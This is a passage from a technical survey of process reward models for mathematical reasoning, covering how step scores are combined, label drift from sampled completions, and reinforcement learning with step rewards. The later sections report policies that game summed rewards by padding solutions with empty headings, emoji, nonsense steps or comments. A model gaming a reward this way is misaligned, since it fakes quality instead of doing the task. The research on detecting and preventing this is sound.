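The maximum, which scores a solution by its best step and so ignores every mistake, reached 45.88%, only 1.6 points below the mean. Since a rule this bad in principle loses so little, accuracy in this test is a poor guide to the merits of the better rules. One reason is that the solutions were short, averaging between 2.6 and 3.9 steps depending on the policy and problem set. If each step scores 0.98, the product is 0.94 for three steps and 0.92 for four, a much smaller gap than between five steps and thirty.

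Best-of-N accuracy is also insensitive to large differences between PRMs. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained four PRMs on different kinds of labels and scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. The PRMs' average best-of-8 accuracies ranged only from 64.3% to 65.9%, but their average F1 scores on ProcessBench, where the PRM has to locate the first mistake, ranged from 28.9 to 56.5. Best-of-N accuracy is therefore unlikely to differ much between two ways of combining one model's step scores.

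In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM for 14 subjects, from law to physics, and compared the minimum, the mean and the last score. The minimum did best overall, both in best-of-N and in weighted majority voting, where each solution adds its score to the total for its final answer. In the bidirectional test, the mean beat the minimum. The training labels may explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues had a language model find the first incorrect step and discarded everything after it, whereas the bidirectional PRM learned from completion-based labels. A PRM trained to spot wrong steps should give more informative minimum scores, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the labels were the cause.

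*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared only the product and the last score in best-of-8, leaving out the minimum and citing the minor difference that Lightman and colleagues had found. The averages were within 0.1 points of each other for two of the three policies, and the last score led by 1 point for the third.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* compared six PRMs on MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside for testing, with solutions from three policies. It multiplied the step scores of the three PRMs that output probabilities and took the minimum for the three that used other scales. The PRMs in the first group averaged 55.2%, 54.2% and 53.8%, and those in the second averaged 52.0%, 49.6% and 46.1%. No model appears under both rules, so the gap could come entirely from the training methods.

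The same paper does contain a more direct test of the minimum, inside the training of a PRM. Its PRM learns only from whether the final answer is right, so the training procedure has to combine the predicted error probabilities of all prefixes into one prediction for the solution. Taking the highest error probability is the minimum rule turned around. It failed. The PRM learned to predict almost no error at any early step and to raise the probability sharply at the last one, since the complete solution is enough to predict the outcome. The replacement is a weighted sum,

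p = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

where pₜ is the error probability of the prefix that ends at step *t*. A very small α gives the highest error probability and a very large one gives the average. The main experiments use α = 1. If one applies the formula to the error probabilities of the flawed five-step solution (four of 0.02 and one of 0.30), the result is 0.09. The plain average is 0.08 and the highest value is 0.30, so despite the paper's title this setting is close to averaging. Where the PRM is sure of the mistake and gives it an error probability of 0.98, the weighted sum is 0.40, between an average of 0.21 and a maximum of 0.98.

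Lowering α brings the rule closer to taking the lowest step score. On ProcessBench, this improves performance on grade-school problems and reduces it on the two Olympiad-level sets. In a separate experiment with labels derived from PRM800K, α = 0.2 gave the best average.

### Dividing out the number of steps

The geometric mean is the obvious correction to the product. It takes the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores:

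G = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the geometric mean of the step scores is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. A solution whose steps all score 0.98 now gets 0.98 whether it has five steps or thirty. The flawed solution gets 0.916, so the correct solution ranks above it.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared the two rules in an experiment that changes the step count directly. Each question has a fixed pool of 32 solutions. The experiment copies one solution and deletes a single step from the copy, chosen so that the derivation has a gap but still ends in the same answer. The copy replaces another candidate, and the PRM scores it afresh. A "flip" occurs if best-of-N now picks a different solution.

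Deleting a step raises the product of the step scores because it removes a factor below 1. If every step in a thirty-step solution scores 0.98, deleting one raises the product from 0.545 to 0.557. The incomplete version therefore scores higher unless the gap lowers the product of the remaining scores by more than 2%. If the other scores don't change, the geometric mean rises only when the deleted step scored below that mean.

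Zheng tested seven scoring models on two problem sets, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH-500. The product of the step scores flipped more often than the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of model and problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average, and 11 of the differences were statistically significant. The product also flipped more often than the minimum, by 10.1 points, and more often than the last score, by 12.7 points.

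Some flips could have happened because the copy displaced the previous winner. After excluding those cases, Zheng found that the product and the geometric mean differed by 9.9 points, and every remaining flip was to the solution with the missing step. This is the most direct evidence that the product's preference for fewer steps affects which solution wins.

The gap varies widely between models. For a PRM from the Qwen team, whose developers themselves multiply step scores, the remaining cases had 12 flips against 7 among 397 GSM8K questions, and 17 against 11 among 302 MATH-500 questions. Neither difference is statistically significant. The largest gap, 26.7 points, was for a small general reward model that Zheng adapted to score prefixes.

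The geometric mean corrects for step count, but it is no longer the probability that every step is correct, so it leaves out the real extra risk of error in a longer solution. Unlike the product, it also depends on where steps begin and end. Padding raises it too, in this example slightly more than it raises the ordinary mean. Adding five filler steps scored at 0.99 lifts the flawed solution from 0.916 to 0.952, a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the ordinary mean.

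The geometric mean can also obscure a mistake to which the PRM gives a very low score. Consider a thirty-step solution with one step at 0.01 and the rest at 0.98. The product is below 0.01 and the minimum is 0.01, but the geometric mean is 0.84, so this solution would rank above a correct one whose steps all scored 0.83. The ordinary mean penalizes the mistake even less, giving the solution 0.95.

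*TrajSelector* (2025), a method for choosing among the outputs of reasoning models, takes the arithmetic mean of its step scores. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which scores solutions to problems with images, uses the geometric mean, which was best or nearly best among five rules in best-of-8. The other rules, which included the share of steps judged correct and the position of the first error, mostly gave similar results.

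In Zheng's results on the unedited pools, the product and the geometric mean had similar accuracy with the Qwen PRM but often picked different solutions. Each picked a correct answer for 447 of 500 GSM8K questions. On MATH-500, the product picked 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369. The two rules picked different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K questions and 216 of the MATH-500 questions, and in most of those cases both solutions ended in the right answer.

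## 2023 to 2025: Labels from sampled completions, and scores that drift along a solution

Multiplying step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that its step is correct. From late 2023, many developers trained PRMs on labels from sampled completions, because paying people to check steps is expensive. Such a label estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer from a given point, and that chance changes along a solution even when every step is correct.

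### How completions turn into labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. Their method needs problems with known final answers but no human judgement of any step:

1. A policy writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps.
2. For each step *t*, a model called the completer receives the problem and steps 1 to *t* and writes *k* endings.
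3. A program compares the *k* final answers with the known one and counts the matches, *K*.
4. The soft label of step *t* is K/k. The hard label is 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

If three of eight endings are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The team sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models and used LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, to write eight endings per step. This produced about 440,000 labelled solutions. The team trained its PRMs on the hard labels, mainly because they fit ordinary language-model training, with one token for each label.

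To check the labels, the team judged 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. The hard labels were right 86% of the time when a 70-billion-parameter completer generated four endings per step. More endings made the hard labels worse, because even a poor step became more likely to have at least one ending that succeeded. If each ending has a 0.2 chance of success, at least one succeeds 59% of the time with four endings, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of endings grew, but PRMs trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well.

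Labelling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 completions at k = 8. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced this number in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first mistake. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and samples completions from its midpoint. If any completion reaches the right answer, OmegaPRM treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise it searches the first half. In the paper's illustration, it tests steps 4, 6 and 7, finds success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0, and places the first mistake at step 7. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of sixteen. OmegaPRM also stores all completions in a tree and searches them in turn. With the same amount of compute, it produced 15 million labels, while testing every step produced 200,000.

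The search treats a prefix as containing a mistake when none of its completions reaches the right answer. Suppose a correct prefix of a solution to a hard problem leads to the right answer one time in ten. All eight completions will then fail 43% of the time. When they do, the search moves to the first half and never returns to the second, so it places the mistake too early.

Length enters the labels here as well. OmegaPRM chooses which wrong solutions to search partly by a priority of

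0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(n/500)

where *c* is the success rate at the point where the completion began and *n* is the number of tokens in the completion. The formula favours failures that started from a promising point, much as Lightman and colleagues favoured convincing wrong answers. It also lowers the priority of a completion by 10% for every 500 tokens, so the training labels come somewhat more often from short solutions.

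### Where the drift comes from

Let Vₜ be the true chance that the completer reaches the right answer after steps 1 to *t*. If the same model writes the solutions and the completions, the next step of the solution is a random draw from the steps that a completion might take, so rises and falls in V cancel out. Across all solutions, the average of V therefore stays at *p*, the share of solutions that end correctly. The soft label equals Vₜ on average, however many completions one samples, so its average doesn't drift either. (This counts a finished solution at its final value, 1 or 0, at all later indices.)

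Separating the solutions by outcome changes the picture. A prefix with value Vₜ ends correctly with probability Vₜ, so promising prefixes make up more of the successful solutions than of the failed ones. The averages in the two groups are

E[Vₜ | ends correctly] = p + Var(Vₜ)/p

E[Vₜ | ends wrongly] = p − Var(Vₜ)/(1 − p)

The variance never decreases from one step to the next, because each step reveals more about the outcome. After the last step, V is 1 or 0 and the variance is p(1 − p). By then the first average has risen to 1 and the second has fallen to 0.

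In a hypothetical problem with three-step solutions, the chance of success after step 1 is 0.5. Step 2 moves it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and step 3 moves it to 1 or 0. Half of the solutions end correctly, and 80% of those had a 0.8 chance of success after step 2. The average chance after step 2 is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for solutions that end correctly, and 0.32 for those that end wrongly.

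| Label | Solutions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft | end correctly | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Soft | end wrongly | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Hard, k = 8 | all | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.50 |
| Hard, k = 8 | end correctly | 0.996 | 0.966 | 1 |
| Hard, k = 8 | end wrongly | 0.996 | 0.866 | 0 |
| Soft, stronger completer | all | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.50 |
| Soft, stronger completer | end correctly | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1 |
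| Soft, stronger completer | end wrongly | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |

Hard labels drift down even when one averages over all solutions. The chance that at least one of *k* completions succeeds is

1 − (1 − V)^k

For k above 1 this function is concave, so a fall in V lowers it by more than an equal rise in V raises it. At k = 8, a rise in V from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 0.004, because the label was already almost certain to be 1, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 subtracts 0.164. The average therefore drops from 0.996 to 0.916 and then to 0.5.

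Within correct solutions, though, hard labels drift much less than soft ones. Hard labels start near 1, dip slightly and return to 1. Wang and colleagues report similar scores for one correct solution to a Hungarian exam question, with 0.99 at step 1, 0.85 at steps 2 and 6, and 0.93 at step 8, the last. In a wrong solution to the same question, the score drops from 0.99 to 0.53 at the first faulty step and is 0.38 by the end. One question is weak evidence, but a PRM trained on hard labels need not give correct solutions steadily rising scores.

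Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, use a label that lies between soft and hard. They derive it from a training objective that rewards right answers but penalizes a policy for moving far from its starting point. With a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the label becomes

(1/η) × ln(1 − V + V·e^η)

where η sets the balance between the two aims. Values of η near zero give the soft label, and very large ones give 1 whenever success is possible at all. The function is again concave, so the average label drifts down. In the three-step example it goes from 0.72 to 0.66 to 0.50 with η = 2, and from 0.93 to 0.91 to 0.50 with η = 10. The team used both settings, one for each of two policies, and each policy completed its own solutions, as the derivation above assumes. Best-of-N accuracy rose by about 1% on grade-school problems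 and 2–3% on competition problems compared with PRMs trained on other labels. Those tests don't show whether the drift in the labels helped, hurt or made no difference.

### When another model completes the solutions

If a model stronger than the policy writes the completions, even the average soft label drifts down. Before the first step, the label would equal the completer's success rate. After the last step nothing remains to complete, so the average is the share of solutions that the policy got right. If the completer solves 90% of the problems and the policy solves 50%, the average therefore falls 40 points from start to end. The last three rows of the table show a case with a stronger completer, whose chance of success is 0.9 after step 1 and 0.95 or 0.6 after step 2. If the completer is weaker than the policy, the average rises instead.

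A strong completer with hard labels produces almost no negative labels before the last step. With the values just given and k = 8, the average hard label is above 0.999 at steps 1 and 2, then 0.5 at step 3. Labels before the last step therefore carry hardly any information, and the last label only shows whether the answer is right. Actual labels are less extreme because real mistakes can mislead even a strong model in all eight completions.

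The completer and the policy differ in practice. Wang and colleagues used a single 7-billion-parameter completer to label solutions from models of two sizes, so the labels could drift in a different direction for each size. A label of 0.5 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed chance that the policy that wrote the solution would finish it correctly, because the label depends on which model completes it.

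### Accurate as a forecast, wrong as a judgement

The drift is a bias by the standard of correctness that applies here, because the soft label in the example's correct solutions is 0.5 at step 1 and 1 at step 3, although both steps are right. The same numbers would be correct as forecasts.

Some uses of process scores, such as guided search, require a forecast of whether a step will lead to a correct answer. In guided search, the policy proposes several versions of the next step and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen consider value models particularly suitable for this task, since a correct step may not bring the solution closer to the answer. The versions share the same index and prefix, so a drift common to all of them doesn't affect the choice. Drift does matter when comparing steps at different positions or using one cutoff to decide which step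 of a solution is wrong.

Flawed solutions that still reach the right answer separate the two meanings most clearly, since only a forecaster has reason to pass the faulty step. The Qwen team trained the same base model once on PRM800K and once on the Math-Shepherd labels, and measured how often each version located the first mistake in ProcessBench. The table compares all flawed solutions with those that end in the right answer. (It leaves out the grade-school set, which has only seven of the latter.)

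| Problem set | PRM800K: all flawed | PRM800K: right answer | Math-Shepherd: all flawed | Math-Shepherd: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.0% | 50.0% | 18.9% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 31.7% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 1.2% |

A right final answer makes little difference to how often the version trained on human labels detects mistakes. It cuts the detection rate of the Math-Shepherd version, which was trained on completions, by 42% to 70%, as one would expect of a model that predicts whether the final answer will be right. However, the rates are so low that the last column represents only nine, seven and three solutions. The Math-Shepherd version misses most mistakes whether or not the final answer is right, so its forecasting can explain only part of the gap between the two models.

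A PRM that forecasts success should also give low scores to correct steps on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern with labels they made from eight completions per step. Their PRM trained on hard labels accepted 90.2% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems, 65.8% of those to MATH problems and 28.0% of those to OlympiadBench problems. Soft labels gave nearly the same results. The version trained on PRM800K accepted 95.3%, 90.1% and 87.3%.

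The Math-Shepherd version doesn't fit this pattern, as it accepted 93.8% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions. So completion-based labels can make a PRM too strict on hard problems or far too lenient. The two sets of labels differ in problems, policies and completers, and any of these could explain the different results.

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings (2024)* explicitly trains a PRM to forecast success. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the expected reward after an action, and here it is the chance of a right answer after a step. The paper criticizes ordinary PRM training for treating the steps of a solution as independent, and trains a PRM to rank them correctly with a margin between their scores. It reports an accuracy gain of 11.6% on MATH-500 for solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Ranking by Q-value places the later of two correct steps higher whenever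 the chance of success improved between them. A PRM trained this way would learn the drift as part of its task, so rising scores over a correct solution would show that training had worked.

### Using only the last score

The last forecast is based on the whole solution, so it supersedes the earlier ones. Suppose a correct solution receives accurate forecasts of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Their product is 0.4 and their minimum is 0.5, although the final answer is certainly right. If a program splits each step in two and both halves get the same forecast, the product falls to 0.16. The last forecast is 1 either way, so using it alone removes this dependence on step count.

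Ranking solutions by their minimum forecast can also select the wrong one. One solution might have forecasts of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 because it took an unpromising route and recovered, while another has 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The second is selected because its minimum is higher, even though it has a 30% chance of being right and the first has a 90% chance. Someone who wants sound reasoning as well as a right answer might still distrust the first solution.

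Human labels don't support using the last step's score to rate a whole solution. They stop at the first mistake, so a model trained on them could give a high score to a well-formed last line even if the solution went wrong long before. This is consistent with *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, which compared seven aggregation rules and found that the last score worked better with completion-based labels.

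*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* helps to explain why. It also trained a model on a mixture of human step labels and final-answer labels, and the last score worked much better there too. In a separate test on balanced samples, the ordinary PRM judged 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of outcomes, while the mixed model judged 79.8% of steps and 74.4% of outcomes correctly. For the last score to work well, then, the model must be trained on whether the final answer is right, and completion-based labels are one way to do this. Even so, the paper chose the minimum for best-of-N and the product for weighted voting, because these worked well across its datasets.

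The Qwen team reached a similar conclusion with its own PRMs. The last score did better than the product or the minimum when the PRMs were trained on completions, but worse when they were trained on labels from people or a prompted language model. Results were less consistent for three public PRMs, all trained on completions as in Math-Shepherd. The table gives their best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven problem sets.

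| PRM | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |

The last score doesn't have the best average for any of the three PRMs. It was the best rule for all three on OlympiadBench, where it beat the product by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but it lost to the product by 2.8 to 5.5 points on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. Without MMLU STEM, it would have the best average for two of the three. Perhaps these PRMs judge final answers less well outside the kind of mathematics they trained on, which would hurt the last score most. In any case, the argument for the last score assumes an accurate forecast, and a PRM with a poor last forecast may do better if its earlier scores also count.

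Drift in the labels also helps to explain why four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. An accurate forecaster would score the final step lowest only when the answer is wrong, since the last score of a correct solution is 1. The policy in that test solves roughly two thirds of problems of this kind, so accurate forecasting would account for about a third of solutions at most. Hard labels could account for more, because if almost every label before the end is 1 and the last is often 0, a PRM that cannot check the answer will be least confident at the final step, whether the answer is right or wrong.

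That cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the four PRMs, both named EurusPRM, learned from labels for whole solutions rather than from completions. In both kinds of training, the final answer determines the labels. Zhang and colleagues blame the habit of tuning PRMs for best-of-N accuracy, which rewards a model for recognizing right answers regardless of the reasoning that produced them.

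### Noise that depends on position

Even a perfect PRM would learn from imperfect labels, since eight completions give only a rough estimate of V. The standard deviation of a soft label is

√(V(1 − V)/k)

With k = 8, this standard error is 0.18 when V is 0.5 and 0.14 when V is 0.8 or 0.2. It is zero after the last step, because the solution already contains its answer. In the three-step example, the labels therefore become more reliable towards the end. The noise doesn't shift the average soft label, but it makes the evidence a PRM gets about early steps less clear than the evidence about final ones.

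Sampling noise does bias hard labels toward 0. At k = 8, a correct step whose completions each have a 0.5 chance of success gets a 0 only once in 256 cases. If that chance is 0.1, the step gets a 0 in 43% of cases. When a correct solution to a hard problem begins with five steps like the second, at least one of them gets a 0 in 94% of cases. Teams that discard everything after the first 0, as the Qwen team did, then keep a wrong label for an early correct step and lose the correct steps that follow.

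*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from sampled completions with the expert labels in ProcessBench. It used four open models as completers, with eight completions per step, and estimated each completer's ability on a problem from 16 fresh solutions. When a completer rarely solved a problem, its labels tended to place the first mistake too early. Labels could also place it too late, because a completer can repair a mistake and still reach the right answer. For the stronger Qwen completers, this happened mostly on problems they usually solved, while for the Llama models it was spread more evenly. On problems that the completer usually solved, most misplaced mistakes were placed too late, and small errors in position were more common than large ones.

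Both errors link a step's label to its position. If the labels place the first mistake too early, the PRM learns to treat correct opening steps on hard problems as wrong. If they place it too late, the PRM learns to accept the first faulty step and perhaps the next one or two. Using a stronger completer reduces early placement but can increase late placement.

SCAN changes the labels in three ways. It takes its correct solutions only from problems that the completer usually solves, and labels every step in them 1 without sampling any completions. In flawed solutions, it gives soft labels to the two steps just before the apparent first mistake, where the true mistake often lies. It divides each soft label by the completer's success rate on the problem and caps the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem 60% of the time, a soft label of 0.3 becomes 0.5.

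The first change removes all the upward drift from the labels of correct solutions. Applying the division to every step would remove most of it. In the three-step example, the average soft label in correct solutions would go from 1 to 0.88 and back to 1, instead of rising from 0.5 to 1. The labels would still fall in solutions that end in a wrong answer.

A PRM trained with SCAN on 101,000 examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter completer reached an average F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for the same base model trained on PRM800K. On OlympiadBench, the SCAN model located 44.9% of first mistakes, compared with 35.7% for the PRM800K model, but it accepted only 45.4% of error-free solutions, compared with 87.3%. It remains much too strict on hard problems. The selection could be the reason, since the model was trained on few correct solutions to problems that were hard for its completer.

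The Qwen team filtered its completion-based labels by prompting a language model to find the first mistake in each solution and keeping the solution only if the completions pointed to the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it located mistakes about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels. The filter removes solutions in which the completer recovered from a mistake or failed after correct work. In these cases, whether the completions reach the right answer doesn't match whether the steps so far are correct. The team's released PRMs, which use this filter, are also the ones that rarely give the final step the lowest score.

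Hard labels clearly beat soft ones after this filtering, though not before it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or incorrect, so a label below 1 on a correct step blurs the difference. In another experiment, they gradually raised the share of completions that had to succeed for a step to get a positive label, from one in eight to seven in eight, and results got steadily worse. A high threshold marks correct early steps on hard problems as wrong, whereas accepting any success keeps most of them positive. Luo and colleagues found the opposite ranking of hard and soft labels on a small test set of MATH problems, where soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy on steps and hard labels 63.3%. They had dropped problems that were too easy or too hard for their policy, but they had no second judge to filter the labels.

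Li and colleagues (2026) keep the forecast and add an estimate of how far to trust it. Their PRM, which scores solutions to problems with images, outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ. Together these describe a Beta distribution, a spread of plausible values for the chance of success. Training maximizes the probability of the observed count, K successes out of 16 completions, instead of treating K/16 as exact. The uncertainty of a step score is then

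σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

For best-of-16, the method averages μ over the steps and subtracts a penalty that grows with the share of steps whose σ exceeds a threshold. Averaged over four problem sets, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the base model, than with a standard PRM that ranks solutions by their mean score, but detection of wrong steps hardly changed.

The method deals with sampling noise, but μ is still a forecast, so it should drift along the solution. Averaging it makes the solution score depend on where extra steps fall. Two closing remarks with forecasts of 1 would raise the mean of the sequence 0.5, 0.8, 1 from 0.77 to 0.86, while two opening remarks at 0.5 would lower it to 0.66. The penalty could strengthen this effect, because for a given κ the uncertainty is greatest when μ is 0.5 and shrinks as the outcome becomes clear. Extra steps near the end of a solution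 would then raise the average forecast and reduce the share of uncertain steps.

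## 2023 to 2026: Policies trained on step scores learn to add steps or to drop them

In best-of-N, the PRM chooses among solutions that already exist. If the policy writes three or four steps per solution, the solutions differ too little in length for a preference for long or short ones to have much effect. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new solutions and training makes highly rewarded text more likely, so the policy's step count can change. Over hundreds of updates, a preference too weak to change best-of-N accuracy by a point can lead to solutions that would not have appeared in any sampled pool.

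The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes two opposite outcomes in mathematics. Some policies add many correct but unnecessary steps, others write extremely few, and neither change improves the answers.

A PRM can cause such failures by scoring equally correct steps differently because of their position, number or length. If even a perfect PRM would have led to the same behaviour, the cause is the formula that turns step scores into rewards. Most of the failures below have more to do with the formula.

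### Every positive score adds to a sum

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given point onwards. If each step's reward is its score, the return at step *t* of an *n*-step solution is

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

If every step scores 0.98, a five-step solution has a return of 4.9 and a thirty-step solution has a return of 29.4. A perfect PRM would give 5 and 30, so more accurate scores don't remove the incentive to write more steps.

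Even a step that the PRM scores as probably wrong increases the sum. A step with a score of 0.15 adds 0.15 more reward than stopping would. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would make steps that scored below 0.5 lower the sum, but unnecessary steps that scored above 0.5 would still raise it.

Summing rewards also makes a step's return depend on its position. The first step's return includes the rewards of all later steps, while the last step's return includes only its own reward. Training algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, and reinforce each step according to the difference, called its advantage. A good baseline removes much of this imbalance, but a poor one can create a new dependence on step count.

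### 2023: One reward per solution

In an early experiment, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) trained a PRM with 300 million parameters on PRM800K and used it to train a policy with 1.3 billion parameters. It combined the step scores into a single reward at the end of the solution, trying their mean, product, maximum and minimum rather than their sum. It trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy.

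The maximum worked best on grade-school problems, where the best PRM-based training raised accuracy by 33% relative to the starting policy. The mean and the minimum lowered accuracy. On competition problems, all four rules did worse than no reinforcement learning, while a reward model that judged whole solutions improved accuracy by about 18%.

Surprisingly, the best rule was the maximum, which ignores every mistake. Pan and colleagues suggest that one decisive step may be enough to reach the right answer. The experiment gives little support for any explanation, since the learning rates and batch sizes differed between rules and the policy was very weak. In a side experiment that used the product and trained only on competition problems, the policy solved 2.6% of them. Pan and colleagues also capped rewards at 0.7. If the cap applied to the solution score, the maximum gave the same reward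 to every solution with any step above 0.7. The results include no step counts, so they don't show whether any rule made solutions longer or shorter.

### 2024: Extra lines, then extra comments

The sum's effect on length was clear in computer programming. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM that treats each line of a program as a step. They labelled a line +1 if at least one of 20 completions from that point passed all the tests, and −1 otherwise. During training, the policy received a reward for passing the tests and a smaller reward from the PRM after every line.

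The policy could collect more reward by writing more lines with positive scores. Dai and colleagues therefore used length normalization, dividing each line's reward by the number of lines in the program. The total PRM reward is then a mean rather than a sum, so it stays between −1 and 1 regardless of length.

The policy could still raise the mean by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code. For example, a ten-line program with six lines scored +1 followed by four scored −1 has a mean of 0.2. Adding ten comments at the start, each scored +1, raises the mean to 0.6, although the program still fails.

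A comment doesn't stop a program from being completed correctly, so +1 is an accurate label and the high scores for comments are not a bias. The problem is averaging, which gives a harmless line as much weight as a useful one. As a second remedy, Dai and colleagues labelled comments 0 when training the PRM. The ten comments then lower the program's mean from 0.2 to 0.1.

However, very poor programs can still gain from padding, even with the neutral label. If three lines score +1 and seven score −1, the mean is −0.4, and adding ten comments scored 0 raises it to −0.2. The PRM's reward also counts for more in these programs, because the team gave it ten times as much weight when a program failed the tests as when it passed.

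With both remedies in place, adding the PRM's reward raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved from 27.5% to 28.5% for one policy and from 28.2% to 28.9% for another. Also using the PRM to initialize PPO's baseline raised the two shares further, to 30.1% and 29.8%.

### 2024: Rewards for steps that the PRM rejects

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in mathematics. They trained a PRM on completion-based hard labels, with eight completions per step, and added its step scores to a reward of 5 for a right final answer. Six unnecessary steps scored at 0.98 each were therefore worth more than a right answer.

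Step count and length both rose sharply during training. In one solution, the policy began with five vague headings, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which the PRM scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then wrote steps of one word or an emoji. The PRM gave three of these 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13, yet the solution's total return was 146.42. The headings account for less than 5 of that, and a right answer would add 5, so the solution must have had more than 130 further steps.

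The PRM scored the nonsense at the end of this example between 0.12 and 0.20. These clear rejections suggest that it can classify at least some meaningless repetition as poor, contrary to Gao and colleagues' conclusion, but summing the scores turned them into rewards. The empty headings contain no mistake, so their high scores are defensible as judgements of correctness, even though the headings contribute nothing to the solution.

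The team then edited a correct solution by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the last sentence. The first two edits greatly increased the sum, even when the reward included a length penalty that subtracts *k* × *c* from the score of step *k*. An extra step still increases the sum if its score exceeds *k* × *c*. With *c* = 0.02, for example, a step scored at 0.98 increases the sum only if it is step 48 or earlier.

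Length normalization handled the first two edits better. But with enough repetitions of the last sentence, the edited solution still scored higher than the original.

Gao and colleagues propose two other remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

reward of step k = min(rₖ − η, 0)

With a threshold of η = 0.9, a step scored at 0.98 gets 0 and a nonsense step scored at 0.15 gets −0.75. No step can raise the total, so the formula favours solutions with fewer steps, since each additional step could fall below the threshold.

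The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no PRM reward, and the one before it gets its full score. If a four-step solution has scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.70 and 0.95, the rewards are 0.01, 0.27, 0.70 and 0. Summing the rewards from any step before the last gives that step's own score, because the later scores cancel. For example, the return from step 2 is 0.27 + 0.70 = 0.97. The policy therefore cannot raise such a step's return by adding more steps after it, except through the reward for the right answer.

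The table compares the formulas on three solutions. The first two have only correct steps, each scored 0.98. The third has five correct steps and 100 nonsense steps, the latter each scored 0.15.

| Total PRM reward | 5 correct steps | 30 correct steps | 5 correct, 100 nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.9 | 29.4 | 19.9 |
| Mean (length normalization) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
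| Clip, η = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −75 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Delta gives all three solutions the same total because the total is always the first step's score. It still discourages the nonsense steps because the return from each is only 0.15, far below that of a correct step.

Delta does not remove any position bias in the scores. If the PRM scores late steps higher than equally correct early ones, the late steps also get higher returns. PPO's baseline can learn and subtract this difference if it is similar across solutions.

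In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for five passes through the training problems and tested it on MATH.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.9% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| Right answer + sum of scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
| Right answer + normalized scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Right answer + normalized scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
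| Right answer + Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answer + Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The normalized scores in the table come from a standard normalization, which moves the zero point to about the average score but does not divide by step count. Steps with above-average scores still add to the sum, which may be why this version still failed, though later.

Clip and Delta prevent the damage but improve accuracy little beyond training on the answer reward alone. Across six policies, using both changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with that baseline. The gains were somewhat larger when the policy sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next token.

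### 2025: Training on the lowest step score

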